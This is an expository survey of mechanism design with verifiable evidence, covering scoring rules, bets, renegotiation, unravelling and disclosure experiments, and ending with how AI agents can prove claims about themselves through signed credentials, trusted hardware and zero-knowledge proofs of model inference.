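### Forecasts that cancel out

When evidence was certain, the direct mechanism of Banerjee and colleagues could fine an agent whose claim lacked support. When evidence is uncertain, an honest agent may lack support by chance. Even when damage is high, an honest plaintiff has no log 60% of the time, so this fine would punish many true claims. Banerjee and Chen instead use what agents know about these probabilities.

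A planner can find out what someone expects by using a *scoring rule*, which pays for a forecast according to what then happens. Let x be 1 if the plaintiff shows the log and 0 if he does not. Suppose the defendant forecasts a probability r and loses K(x − r)², where K is a sum of money. If the true probability is p, his expected loss is

> K p(1 − p) + K (p − r)².

The first term does not depend on his forecast, and the second is smallest when r = p, so he does best by forecasting what he believes.

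An ordinary scoring rule would make him pay even when everyone is honest. Banerjee and Chen avoid this by making scoring rules compete, so that the payments cancel in equilibrium. For example, the judge could compare the defendant's forecast r with a rival forecast r₀ that follows from the plaintiff's claim, and pay the defendant

> K (x − r₀)² − K (x − r)².

The defendant cannot change r₀, so he still does best by choosing r = p. If the two forecasts are the same, the payment is zero whether or not the log appears.

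Suppose K is 100,000 dollars and the damage is medium. The plaintiff says "high", which implies a forecast of 0.4, but always shows the log when he has it. The defendant can forecast 0.6 and gain K (0.6 − 0.4)², or 4,000 dollars, on average. If the plaintiff instead hides the log one time in three, the best forecast is 0.4 and the defendant gains nothing by disagreeing.

### Forecasting a refutation instead of waiting for one

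The next problem is that evidence may refute a lie only very rarely. Suppose the damage is medium, the plaintiff says "high", and there is a 1% chance that the hospital that treated him has a record ruling this out. The hospital would hand over such a record for a small reward. The lie could gain the plaintiff 50,000 dollars, so a fine that applies only when the record turns up would have to exceed

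> 50,000 / 0.01 = 5 million dollars.

Few plaintiffs could pay this, and an even rarer record would require an even larger fine.

Banerjee and Chen use forecasts of refutation to avoid such fines. In this example, the judge could ask the defendant how likely it is that the hospital will refute the plaintiff's claim, and compare his answer with a rival forecast of zero. With K at 100,000 dollars, a defendant who answers 1% receives 1,990 dollars if the record turns up and pays 10 dollars if it does not. His average gain is

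> 0.01 × 1,990 − 0.99 × 10 = 10 dollars.

If the plaintiff's claim is true, nobody can refute it, so the defendant always loses money by forecasting a probability of refutation above zero. The judge can therefore fine the plaintiff whenever the defendant forecasts a refutation, without waiting to see whether one occurs. A fine of 60,000 dollars is enough to deter a lie worth 50,000. The judge should keep the money, since a defendant who received it would want to forecast refutations of true claims too.

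The rarity of the record now affects the defendant's reward instead of the plaintiff's fine. This makes the fine affordable, but the reward can be very small. With the same K, if the chance of a record were one in a thousand, a correct forecast would earn the defendant only 10 cents on average.

### Betting against a claimed distribution

Forecasts of refutation deal with lies that someone has some chance of refuting. If nobody can refute the false claim that the state is c, then under NPD some agent cannot reproduce the evidence he would have in c. Another agent can then profit by betting against the distribution the claim implies.

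Banerjee and Chen explain this with a deck of cards from which one card is missing. Suppose someone claims that a deck is complete, but you know that it has no ace of spades. You will draw one card at random. You are offered a bet that pays you 1 dollar if you draw any other card and costs you 60 dollars if you draw the ace of spades. The expected value of the bet is

> complete deck: (51 × 1 − 1 × 60) / 52 ≈ −0.17,
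>
> ace of spades missing: +1.

You accept the bet only if the card is missing, so your willingness to bet reveals that the deck is incomplete, even though no single draw can prove it.

In the trial, the scan plays the role of the missing card. If the plaintiff says "high", the judge can offer the defendant a bet that pays him 1 dollar if no scan appears and costs him 150 dollars if one does. If the damage is medium, the defendant is certain to gain a dollar from the bet. If the damage is high and the plaintiff shows all his evidence, the defendant loses 51 cents on average.

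A bet can also expose a claim of "medium" when the damage is high. The judge offers the defendant an even bet of one dollar that the plaintiff will show no evidence. If the damage is medium, the log appears 60% of the time, so the defendant loses 20 cents on average. If the damage is high, the plaintiff has something to show at most 41% of the time, so the defendant gains at least 18 cents on average, even if the plaintiff hides evidence.

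The planner needs a bet that works against every way of withholding evidence. Let b(E) be the amount the challenger receives if agent i presents E. The planner chooses these amounts so that

> Σ_E b(E) p_i(E | c) < 0 and Σ_E b(E) q(E) > 0

for every distribution q that agent i could produce in s by withholding evidence. Such a bet always exists if agent i cannot imitate c. The distributions he can produce form a convex set, and if the distribution for c lies outside it, some plane separates the two. The position of the plane gives the amounts to pay.

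Banerjee and Chen call this kind of offer a *test allocation*. The defendant prefers to take the bet in one state and to refuse it in the other, even though his preferences over awards never change. The bet therefore provides the preference reversal that Maskin's mechanism needs, and the planner constructs the bet from the evidence alone.

The bet can go wrong if the plaintiff hides evidence that supports a true claim. If damage is high and he always hides the scan, betting against him becomes profitable. The planner therefore also has to reward him for showing all his evidence whenever someone might bet, but pay nothing for evidence when nobody bets. The full mechanism is complicated in large part because the forecasts, bets and rewards must not spoil the incentives that the others create.

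### When agents are unsure of the state too

So far, every agent has known the state. If agents have only private information about it, the planner can no longer check one agent's claim against another's, because honest agents may disagree. Even partial implementation becomes difficult. The planner needs *incentive compatibility*, meaning that each agent does best by being honest if the others are honest.

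*Bayesian implementation with verifiable information* (Peralta, 2019) studies full implementation in this setting, using direct mechanisms in which the planner asks agents for their evidence as well as their information. Peralta shows that a planner can implement an allocation in this way if and only if the allocation is incentive compatible and satisfies a condition called *evidence distinguishability*. Incentive compatibility makes honesty an equilibrium, and evidence distinguishability lets the planner eliminate the other equilibria.

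Peralta also connects this result to *Bayesian monotonicity*, the counterpart of Maskin monotonicity for agents with private information. If an evidence-distinguishable allocation would be incentive compatible even if agents were not asked for evidence, it satisfies Bayesian monotonicity for all joint lies that Peralta calls verifiable deceptions. This fits evidence into the older theory, as Kartik and Tercieux's work also does.

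Banerjee and Chen instead use a generalised version of NPD, which they call GNPD. Their Theorem 2 shows that GNPD is sufficient if agents are *informationally small*, meaning that each agent's information adds little to what the others know together. This idea comes from a 2002 paper by Richard McLean and Andrew Postlewaite.

For example, suppose several witnesses each have a 90% chance of being right about whether the damage is medium or high, and their errors are independent. The judge follows the majority. With three witnesses, one can change the result only if the other two disagree, which happens 18% of the time. With eleven witnesses, one can change the result only if the others split five to five, which happens about 0.15% of the time. A witness then expects to gain little by lying, so a modest payment can outweigh that gain.

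This assumption helps a planner with many observers, but it excludes some of the most common disputes. If only the plaintiff and the defendant saw the accident, and each noticed something the other missed, neither is informationally small. GNPD is also only a sufficient condition, so a function that violates it may still be implementable.

The first version of *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* has another result for agents who do not share knowledge of the state, using *rationalizability* instead of Bayes–Nash equilibrium. Rationalizability assumes only that agents are rational, expect each other to be rational, and so on, not that they correctly predict each other's strategies. If the planner may add arbitrarily small transfers, a condition called higher-order measurability is then necessary and sufficient for implementation. The planner can use differences in agents' evidence, in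 their beliefs about each other's evidence, and in their beliefs about those beliefs.

### What the planner has to know

Banerjee and Chen acknowledge that their mechanisms are complex. Participants may have to report the state, present evidence, predict what others will present, and respond to bets whose terms depend on someone else's claim. To see that honesty is their best choice, they have to calculate probabilities and trust that everyone else has done the same. The theorem shows what such rules can achieve in principle, but a court could not simply adopt them.

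Whether people accept a bet also depends on how they feel about risk. In the model, agents care only about the average amount of money they receive. A defendant who dislikes risk might refuse an even bet that gains him 18 cents on average, and then a false claim would stand. The missing-card bet is safer because a defendant who knows that the damage is medium cannot lose it.

The planner must also know the probabilities well enough to set the terms of the bet. Suppose the judge believes that the scan exists in 1% of high-damage cases, but it actually exists in 0.5%. A bet that pays the defendant 1 dollar and costs him 150 if the scan appears would then gain him about 25 cents on average when the damage is high, so he would challenge true claims. The judge could protect honest plaintiffs by making him pay 1,000 dollars if the scan appears, which would deter him from challenging true claims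 at any probability above 0.1%. Her choice of terms is narrower for the log, since any bet about it has to lose money on average at a probability of 0.6 and gain money at 0.41.

Sometimes the agents themselves determine the probabilities. *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2026) studies an agent with private information who searches for evidence to show to the planner, and a related case in which he chooses an action that produces a random signal. The paper concerns partial implementation, but the same choice would matter in the trial. If the plaintiff can decide how hard to look for the log, he can imitate high damage by searching less thoroughly. He would then have no log to hide, and paying him to show it would help only if the payment also covered the cost of finding it.

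## When no one can commit to the rules

In the sequential game between the firm and the environmental group, the government must allow the full project even after the firm shows a study that contradicts its claim of a low threat. Suppose the government cannot commit to this and shrinks the project after seeing the study. The firm would then lose 10 by showing the study and avoid a loss of only 1, so it hides the study. The group would lose 12 by challenging, so it accepts false claims, and the firm can lie safely.

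The parties may also agree between themselves to undo the rules, and in many markets nobody writes any rules in the first place.

### Fines that both parties would rather cancel

A court will enforce a private contract as written, but the parties can replace it at any time and will do so whenever both would gain. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from a 1999 paper by Eric Maskin and John Moore. A seller can improve a product before she delivers it. She and the buyer both know whether she has done so, but the court does not. The product is worth nothing to her. It is worth $10,000 to the buyer unimproved and $20,000 improved, and the improvement costs her $6,000. They would like a contract that sets a price of, say, $16,000 for the improved product and $8,000 otherwise.

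The contract could fine both of them heavily if their reports to the court differ. But once the reports differ, both would rather cancel the contract than pay. A buyer who expects this can deny that the seller made the improvement. If they then split the value of the product equally, the price is 10,000 dollars with the improvement and 5,000 without it. The seller would spend 6,000 to earn an extra 5,000, so she doesn't improve the product. Maskin and Moore showed that when an investment costs more than half of the value it adds, the only contract that survives renegotiation is an empty one. Maskin and Jean Tirole tried to get around this with lotteries, but Banerjee and colleagues note that their solution depends on at least one party being averse to risk.

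Renegotiation threatens only rules that waste something. If every fine goes from one party to the other, and the buyer always gets the product, the parties cannot both gain by changing the result. But the game is then zero-sum, like the one in Bull and Watson's court, so it matters who has the evidence.

Banerjee and colleagues assume that the parties can predict how they would renegotiate any result, that neither accepts a change for the worse, and that they leave no possible gains unclaimed. They prove in their Theorem 5 that a contract between two parties can implement f under these conditions, for all preferences that make f efficient, if and only if every two states with different prescribed outcomes satisfy one of the following:

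- **(a)** One party can refute each of the two states when the other state is true.
- **(b)** Both parties can refute one of the states when the other is true, and neither can do the reverse.

The next table applies this to the seller's improvement. The last column covers the easier case where f only sets a price, and everyone knows the seller wants a higher price and the buyer a lower one.

| Evidence | Contract that works for all preferences | Higher price for the improved product |
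|---|---|---|
| Buyer can prove that she improved it, or that she did not | yes, by (a) | yes |
| Both can prove that she improved it, neither that she did not | yes, by (b) | yes |
| Only the seller has evidence, which proves that she improved it | no | yes |
| Seller can prove that she improved it, buyer that she did not | no | yes |
| Only the buyer has evidence, which proves that she improved it | no | no |

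In the first row, the buyer might have a private test that the product either passes or fails. The contract can put the burden of proof on him, so that he pays 16,000 dollars unless he shows a failed test. He has a failed test only if the seller has not improved the product, in which case he shows it and pays 8,000. The improvement costs her 6,000 and raises her payment by 8,000, so she makes it.

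In the last row, the buyer's only evidence would raise the price he pays. Suppose a contract had an equilibrium with the right price in each state. If the seller sends the messages she would send after improving the product, while the buyer sends the messages he would send if she had not, the court cannot tell whether she is lying or he is lying and hiding his proof. If the resulting price is above 8,000 dollars, a seller who has not improved the product gains by lying. If it is 8,000 or less, a buyer who should pay 16,000 gains by lying. So even partial implementation is impossible here, whereas without renegotiation a large fine on both parties was enough to achieve it.

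The same argument rules out the third and fourth rows in the middle column, but only for parties who would lose by showing their evidence. Banerjee and colleagues require the contract to work whatever the parties want, so it has to work for these parties too. When the seller gains by proving the improvement, the contract can pay her more for the proof. The theorem therefore makes renegotiation look more damaging than it is in disputes where the parties' interests are obvious.

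When (a) or (b) does hold, a version of the direct mechanism with only two fines is enough. A party pays the other party one unit if he cannot support his own claim, and two units if the other's evidence refutes it. One unit is more than the outcome is worth to either of them. Suppose the unit is 9,000 dollars. A buyer who falsely denies the improvement lacks the failed test that should go with his claim, so he pays 9,000 dollars to save 8,000. If the seller falsely claims to have made the improvement, the buyer shows the failed test and she pays him 18,000 dollars.

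### Unravelling

Now suppose there is no contract or mechanism. A seller's product has a quality of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely, and she has a certificate that proves which. She can show it or keep quiet. Buyers compete for the product, so they pay the average quality they expect after seeing what she shows.

If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 2.5, and sellers with a quality of 3 or 4 would do better to show their certificates. This lowers the price that silence can earn, which gives others a reason to speak up:

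| Qualities still silent | Price for silence | Who gains by showing a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 3 and 4 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | nobody |

Economists call this process *unravelling*. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both described it in 1981. Their result, as summarised in *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015), is that the seller discloses everything in every *sequential equilibrium*, which requires people to respond sensibly even to events they did not expect. Without that requirement, there could be a Nash equilibrium in which buyers pay 2.5 whatever they see and no seller shows anything. The requirement rules this out because a buyer who saw a certificate for quality 4 would have no reason to refuse to pay more than 2.5.

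Unravelling therefore fully implements one particular f, the one that sets the price equal to the quality, without a planner or fines. Sellers only need to prove a minimum quality, not their exact quality, like the worker who can show that he made at least ten units. This is enough because buyers will assume that a seller who could prove more would have done so.

This reasoning depends on buyers knowing that the seller has a certificate. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in 1985. Suppose half of all sellers, whatever their quality, have no certificate. Silence may now be innocent, and sellers with bad certificates can hide among those who have none. The price x for silence must satisfy

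> x = the average quality of sellers who have no certificate, or who have one showing quality x or less.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, show that exactly one price satisfies this condition. Here, sellers with certificates for quality 1 or 2 stay silent. Each of these two groups makes up one eighth of all sellers, so

> x = (½ × 2.5 + ⅛ × 1 + ⅛ × 2) / (½ + ⅛ + ⅛) ≈ 2.17.

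A seller with an excellent product and no certificate gets 2.17, the same as a seller who hides proof that her product is poor. If only a tenth of sellers lacked certificates, the price for a seller who shows none would fall to about 1.46, and only sellers with a certificate for quality 1 would hide it. This would hurt honest sellers without proof more, but there would be fewer of them.

### How people read silence

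Unravelling also depends on buyers being suspicious enough of silence. Suppose every seller has a certificate. If buyers pay 1.8 for goods from silent sellers, sellers of quality 2 will still disclose. But if buyers pay 2.2, those sellers will hide their certificates along with sellers of quality 1, and buyers will overpay for goods with an average quality of 1.5.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found this kind of mistake in a laboratory. Senders who could disclose private information to receivers or withhold it disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. The senders' beliefs about the receivers were accurate on average, and those who withheld more did so in line with these beliefs, so they were taking advantage of a mistake they correctly expected receivers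 to make.

Field studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades, cited in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), also found that sellers withheld more bad news than the theory predicts. The paper's own experiment examines a further problem, which is that people can often choose which evidence to show, not just whether to stay silent.

Suppose customers leave good reviews 70% of the time for a good product and 30% of the time for a bad one, and a buyer starts with even odds. If the seller has a single review and it is good, the buyer should believe there is a 70% chance that the product is good. But if she has ten reviews and picks one to show, she will have at least one good review about 97% of the time even if the product is bad. Seeing a good review then raises the probability to only about 51%. Normality fails here because the seller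 cannot show all ten reviews, and the buyer learns almost nothing even though the review is genuine.

In the experiment, a sender saw a state and N signals about it, and could show a receiver at most K of them. The receiver then guessed the state. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders wanted the guess to be as high as possible. Farina and colleagues ran six treatments, in which K was 1 or 3 and, for each K, N was K, 10 or 50. Everyone knew both numbers, so a mistaken belief about N could not explain why a receiver misread the evidence.

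When N equaled K, senders often concealed bad signals. With more signals available, concealment almost disappeared because senders nearly always had good ones to show. Receivers became more sceptical as N rose, but not enough. They were similarly over-optimistic about missing and selected evidence, but selection did more damage overall because it was much more common.

A minority of senders, however, showed their best signals when the state was high but held them back when it was low, apparently to avoid misleading anyone. Farina and colleagues call these senders *deception averse*. Their behaviour made communication more informative than the theory predicts, especially when N was large.

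This complicates the remedy of making everyone disclose K signals. Such a rule does not reduce selection when senders have plenty of good signals. Even when N equals K, simulations by Farina and colleagues suggest that the rule can help or hurt, because deception-averse senders convey something by staying silent.

### When commitment is worth nothing

In a 2017 *American Economic Review* paper, Hart and colleagues find a broad class of problems in which receivers who read evidence correctly gain nothing from committing in advance to how they will respond. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) traces this line of research to a 2004 paper by Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein, who studied a listener deciding whether to accept or reject a request.

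Their main example is a dean who wants to pay a professor what he is worth, while the professor wants as much as possible. With probability 50%, the professor has no evidence and is worth 60 on average. With probability 25%, he has good evidence, such as an acceptance letter from a journal, and is worth 90. Otherwise, he has a rejection letter and is worth 30. Without commitment, the professor shows good evidence and hides bad evidence. The dean pays 90 for good evidence and 50 for silence, the average value of the professors who show nothing.

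The best rule the dean can commit to is what she would do anyway. She could promise to reward a professor for handing over a rejection letter, but he would show it only if she paid him at least as much as she pays a professor who stays silent. She wanted the letter so that she could pay him less than a professor without evidence, so the promise would not help her.

Hart and colleagues prove this equivalence for any finite number of types of agent under the following assumptions:

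- The agent can always show all his evidence, and Green and Laffont's nested range condition holds.
- Every type wants the largest possible reward.
- Whatever the receiver believes, she has one ideal reward, and she likes other rewards less the further they are from it in either direction. Her payoff also changes smoothly with the reward.
- The agent is *truth-leaning*. He reveals everything if hiding something would not earn him more, and there is a tiny chance that he reveals everything in any case.

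Under these assumptions, all truth-leaning equilibria give the same outcome, which is also the only outcome of the receiver's best mechanism. They show by examples that none of the assumptions can simply be dropped.

The result does not cover every equilibrium. In a variation on the example, 20% of professors have only an acceptance letter and are worth 102, while 5% have both an acceptance and a rejection and are worth 42. The rest are as before. In one equilibrium, both of these types show the acceptance letter, and the dean pays them their average value of 90 and everyone else 50. In another, no professor shows anything and the dean pays everyone 60. If a professor did show her an acceptance letter, she would assume he was hiding a rejection and pay him 42.

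The dean's average squared error is 294 in the first equilibrium and 594 in the second. Hart and colleagues point out that the second equilibrium passes all the standard tests for excluding implausible beliefs. Truth-leaning excludes it because professors who have only an acceptance letter would occasionally show it, so the dean would learn to pay 102. A dean who could not rely on this might still want to commit, to ensure that the professors coordinate on the better equilibrium.

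Hart and colleagues also apply their result to the right to remain silent. In the United States, judges and juries may not hold a defendant's silence against him. If the best rule for a court is the one it would follow without any commitment, a promise to ignore silence cannot make its decisions more accurate. But the model covers only accuracy, not other reasons for the right, such as protecting suspects from pressure to confess.

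Ben-Porath and colleagues extend the equivalence to several agents. Suppose a dean can give a job to one of two departments. Each wants the job and privately knows how valuable the appointment would be. Each department's value is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and each has proof of its value half the time. As in the market for certificates, the dean estimates the value of a silent department at 2.17. Her best rule is to choose a favourite department, which gets the job unless the other proves a value of 3 or 4. In that case, the job goes to whichever proves the higher value. Once the dean has seen the evidence, she has no reason to depart from this rule.

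Their theorem requires normality and independent private information across agents. Different types of the same agent may want opposite things but must agree on which outcomes are equally good. The receiver's payoff must be a sum of the agents' payoffs, with weights that depend on their types. Under these assumptions, some equilibrium without commitment matches the best mechanism. Each agent's strategy in that equilibrium is best whatever the others do, so the result also holds if the agents speak in turn.

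This claim is only about the best equilibrium. Suppose a public agency asks residents about a new hospital that some want and others do not. Under certain conditions, residents without proof will honestly say which side they are on, and the agency can use what they say. But in another equilibrium, the agency ignores such statements and does worse.

### When commitment does help

Commitment can become valuable when the types' preferences are allowed to differ more freely. In another example from Hart and colleagues, a professor with no evidence is worth 60 and wants as high a salary as possible. A professor with a rejection letter is worth 30 but wants a salary close to 50, perhaps because a higher one would bring duties he dislikes. The two types are equally likely. Without commitment, neither shows anything and the dean pays 45. If she can commit, she can offer 30 for showing the letter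 and 75 for showing nothing. The professor with the letter shows it, because 30 is 20 away from the salary he wants and 75 is 25 away. The dean is then wrong by 15 about one type instead of both, but she has to keep her promise to pay 75 to someone she now knows is worth 60.

A dislike of hiding evidence has a similar effect. In the original example, suppose concealing a rejection letter feels as bad to the professor as losing 10 in salary. If the dean can't commit to a salary rule, he still hides the letter, because showing it would reduce his pay from 50 to 30. If she can commit, she could pay him 43 if he shows the letter and 53 if he shows nothing. He is then willing to show it, and her average squared error falls from 150 to about 67. Once she has seen the letter, she would rather pay him 30, so he will only show it if he trusts her promise.

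Osun and Ozbay (2025), in a paper also titled *Evidence Games*, tested the equivalence in a laboratory and found that commitment did have value. They show that an aversion to lying can explain their results. The consultancy Bates White adds in its summary of the paper that commitment raised the senders' overall rewards and helped receivers evaluate them more accurately. The tiny preference for truth that Hart and colleagues assume only selects among equilibria, but the receiver can make use of a stronger one.

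Commitment also matters more when someone else knows the truth. If the professor is her only source, the dean cannot pay less for a rejection letter than for silence. But suppose a colleague knows which letters he has, and the dean can impose fines. The professor's evidence differs in all three cases, so a rule that pays him exactly what he is worth is measurable. Under Ben-Porath and Lipman's sequential rules, the dean would pay 30, 60 or 90, whichever he is worth, and her error would fall to zero, provided that the professor and the colleague both believed she would impose the fines and follow the rules after a challenge. A planner therefore still needs commitment in the mechanisms for full implementation, despite the equivalence results.

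No laboratory experiment seems to have tested full implementation with hard evidence yet. The experiments by Brown and colleagues and by Aghion, Fehr and colleagues come closest, but neither gave participants any evidence to show. The disclosure experiments suggest that people readily show evidence that helps them, which is what the mechanisms need after a challenge or when refuting a lie is rewarded. They also suggest that people often misjudge what others are hiding. A planner with fixed rules can avoid part of this problem by fining agents for missing evidence, so nobody has to decide how suspicious to be. The agents still have to predict what the others will show, and no experiment has yet measured how well they do so under such rules.

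## What AI agents can prove about themselves

An AI agent that trades on someone's behalf can often present an *attestation*, a signed or cryptographically checkable statement about what software, model or hardware produced something. An attestation is hard evidence only of what must be true for it to exist, which is often narrower than the claim it accompanies.

Suppose a company's AI agent wants to buy parts from a supplier. It tells the supplier that it is authorized to spend up to $5,000 of the company's money, that it runs model A, which has passed a safety audit, and that it will keep the supplier's prices secret. The agent can prove the first claim fairly well and much of the second. It can't prove the third, because a dishonest agent could present the same evidence.

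### Machine-checked proofs

The strongest evidence an agent can offer is a mathematical proof that a computer can check. The agent writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that every step follows from the stated assumptions. Anyone can rerun the checker.

An agent can show that it has a proof by presenting it, just as a pianist can show that she can play by playing. But a proof is easier to copy than a performance, so another agent may have found it.

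A proof is also only as useful as its assumptions. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes how a company used Anthropic's model Claude to formalise the main theorems behind VEIL, a cryptographic tool that relies on thirty pages of new arguments. Dalal considers the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but not a substitute for thorough peer review. A reviewer would also check whether the assumptions are realistic and whether the definitions mean what they should.

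In the example, the company could prove that its payment program never sends more than 5,000 dollars. The supplier would still need evidence that the agent uses this program.

### Signed credentials

To prove that it has permission to buy, the agent can use digital signatures. Each signer has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which lets anyone check its signatures. The procedure is cheap and has three steps:

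1. The company signs a credential that contains the agent's public key and a list of what the agent may do.
2. The agent signs its order with its own private key and attaches the credential.
3. The supplier checks both signatures and confirms that the order is within the limits.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says outsiders should be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for what it is doing. Agents now often impersonate their users, for example by operating the user's browser. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends access tokens that name both the user who gave the authority and the agent that uses it.

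The signatures prove that someone with the company's key approved the limits and that someone with the agent's key placed the order. They do not prove which model wrote the order, or even that a model did, because a person or another program could use the same key. If a provider signs the statement "model A wrote this order", the signature proves that the provider made the claim, but the claim may still be false. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) calls such a receipt "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". In the theory, the receipt is cheap talk about the model, although the provider cannot later deny making the claim.

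A credential also proves little about what has happened since the company signed it. The company may have withdrawn its permission, or the agent may have shown the same credential to ten suppliers and ordered $5,000 worth of parts from each. Negative claims, such as that the agent has not spent the money elsewhere, are usually hard to prove.

*Provable Authority* (2026) gets around this with a shared record of who may do what. Before a purchase goes through, the system checks that the permission is still valid, reserves the amount against the agent's total limit, and issues a credential that works only once. Like the bank's notice of a bounced cheque, this credential would not exist if the negative claim were false. But the supplier has to trust whoever keeps the record, and the record covers only spending that goes through the system.

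### Trusted hardware

To prove that model A wrote the order, the agent needs evidence about a computation. One source is a *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, a protected part of a computer that isolates a program and encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter it. The procedure uses *hashes*, short fingerprints that change if anything in a file changes. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how it works:

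1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a new pair of keys.
2. The chip hashes the firmware and the image. It signs these hashes and the enclave's public key with a private key that nobody should be able to extract.
3. The model's provider compares the hashes with those of the published image, checks the signature with the chip vendor's public key, and sends the model to the enclave in encrypted form.
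4. The enclave decrypts the model, hashes it, and runs it on the user's prompt.
5. The enclave returns the reply with a new attestation that ties together the model's hash, the prompt and the reply.

If the hardware is secure, the attestation proves that a model with a particular hash produced the reply. The supplier still needs a list of model hashes from someone it trusts, such as an auditor, to learn that this hash belongs to model A.

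Schnabl and colleagues tested the procedure on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which they compressed to fit in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The compressed model produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. On a graphics processor (GPU) without an enclave, the uncompressed model produced 202 tokens a second and cost $0.12 per 100,000 tokens. Running the model in the enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much per token.

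The enclave accounts for only a small part of this difference. Running the compressed model on a similar general-purpose processor without an enclave cost $2.61, about 22 times the GPU price. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPU enclaves could reduce the total overhead to as little as five times, but when they wrote, such an enclave could not split a model across several GPUs.

The supplier also has to trust the chip's vendor. Song points out that this includes trusting the vendor's keys, firmware and protection against indirect leaks of information.

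### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output

A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a particular model produced a reply without relying on trusted hardware, and without revealing the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine what it does. A language model computes its output in a series of layers, each of which works on the results of the one before. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, proves these layers one at a time:

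1. The provider publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them.
2. It runs the model on the prompt and commits to the numbers that pass from each layer to the next.
3. For each layer, it proves that the committed input and weights give the committed output.
4. The verifier checks every proof, and confirms that each layer starts from the output of the previous one and that the last output matches the reply.

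To prove a layer's calculations, the provider rewrites them as equations. The verifier tests these at random points, where a false calculation would almost certainly fail. The points come from a hash of the provider's commitments, so the provider cannot choose points where a false calculation would pass. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a false statement passes a round of tests with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹, if the hash function behaves like a perfectly random one.

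Such proofs used to be far too slow for practical use. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Solberg's system now proves a sequence of 4,096 tokens from a model more than four times that size in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which handles a much larger model. The table gives Solberg's and Song's figures for FlashProve with those for the other systems.

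| System | Model | Proving time | Compared with running the model | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 41–50 times as long | 135 MiB | no |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, 16 billion used per token | 1 second for about 111 tokens | 71–93 times as long | 19 MB | yes |
| NanoZK | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | about 14 minutes (projected) | not given | 83 KB | yes |

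These systems still prove less than "model A wrote this order". Language models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the results vary slightly with the hardware and with how the provider groups requests. Sable and FlashProve therefore use a version of the model that calculates only with integers. In Solberg's test, the integer version had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Integer versions of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks. The proof applies only if the provider serves the integer version, which an audit of the original does not strictly cover.

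The systems also differ in how much of a reply they check. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token. Even when it covers more, it can't show whether the provider cut the reply short. Solberg's proof covers every token, the random choices between tokens, and where the reply ends.

The supplier cannot tell from a commitment alone which model it belongs to. If the weights are public, anyone can check by recomputing Sable's commitment from them. If the weights are secret, the proof shows only that the weights behind this commitment produced the reply, so the supplier needs an audit of the model with that commitment.

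### Checking a sample of the computation

Song avoids the integer version by leaving the provider's normal system unchanged. After the reply, the provider proves that a random sample of its calculations is correct within a tolerance for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the calculations wrong and always pass.

If at least half of the calculations are wrong, each sample has at least an even chance of exposing the provider, so the probability that 105 samples all miss the error is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The probability is set this low because a provider can discard a failed proof and try again. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success would be only about 2⁻⁴¹. Song's system takes 105 samples from each of three groups of checks, or 315 in total. To reduce the tolerated share of wrong calculations from a half to a tenth, it would need 2,073 samples, about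 6.6 times as many.

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) propose a check that needs even less computation. The provider first commits to every intermediate value in the computation. The verifier then picks a random path from the output back to the input and checks only the values along it. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but the guarantee covers only providers that use a model that behaves substantially differently from the one they claim to run, and the check reveals some information about the weights. Anchuri and colleagues recommend it for repeated queries and for providers who face penalties if caught.

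### Test scores and training records

The supplier cares about model A because of its safety audit, so it also needs evidence of the audit. In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, an auditor loads secret test questions into an enclave and the provider loads its model, and neither sees the other's files. The enclave runs the test, signs a statement that links the model's hash to the test and the score, and publishes the statement in a public log. The agent can then show that its order came from the model with that score.

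Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, replace the enclave with a zero-knowledge proof:

1. The auditor chooses how to score the model, and the provider commits to the weights.
2. The auditor chooses the test questions and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider runs the committed model on the questions and proves its score.

A provider that knew the questions before it committed could train the model to answer them. Ben-Porath and Lipman's sequential mechanism uses a similar order of moves. Liang and colleagues measured proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover the models' main operations, but not all of them.

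Neither method proves how the provider trained the model. To do that, the provider would have to prove every training step, including the calculations that change the weights. Liang and colleagues cite a system that takes about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and large language models need far more computation per step. It therefore remains very hard for a provider to prove that it left certain data out of training.

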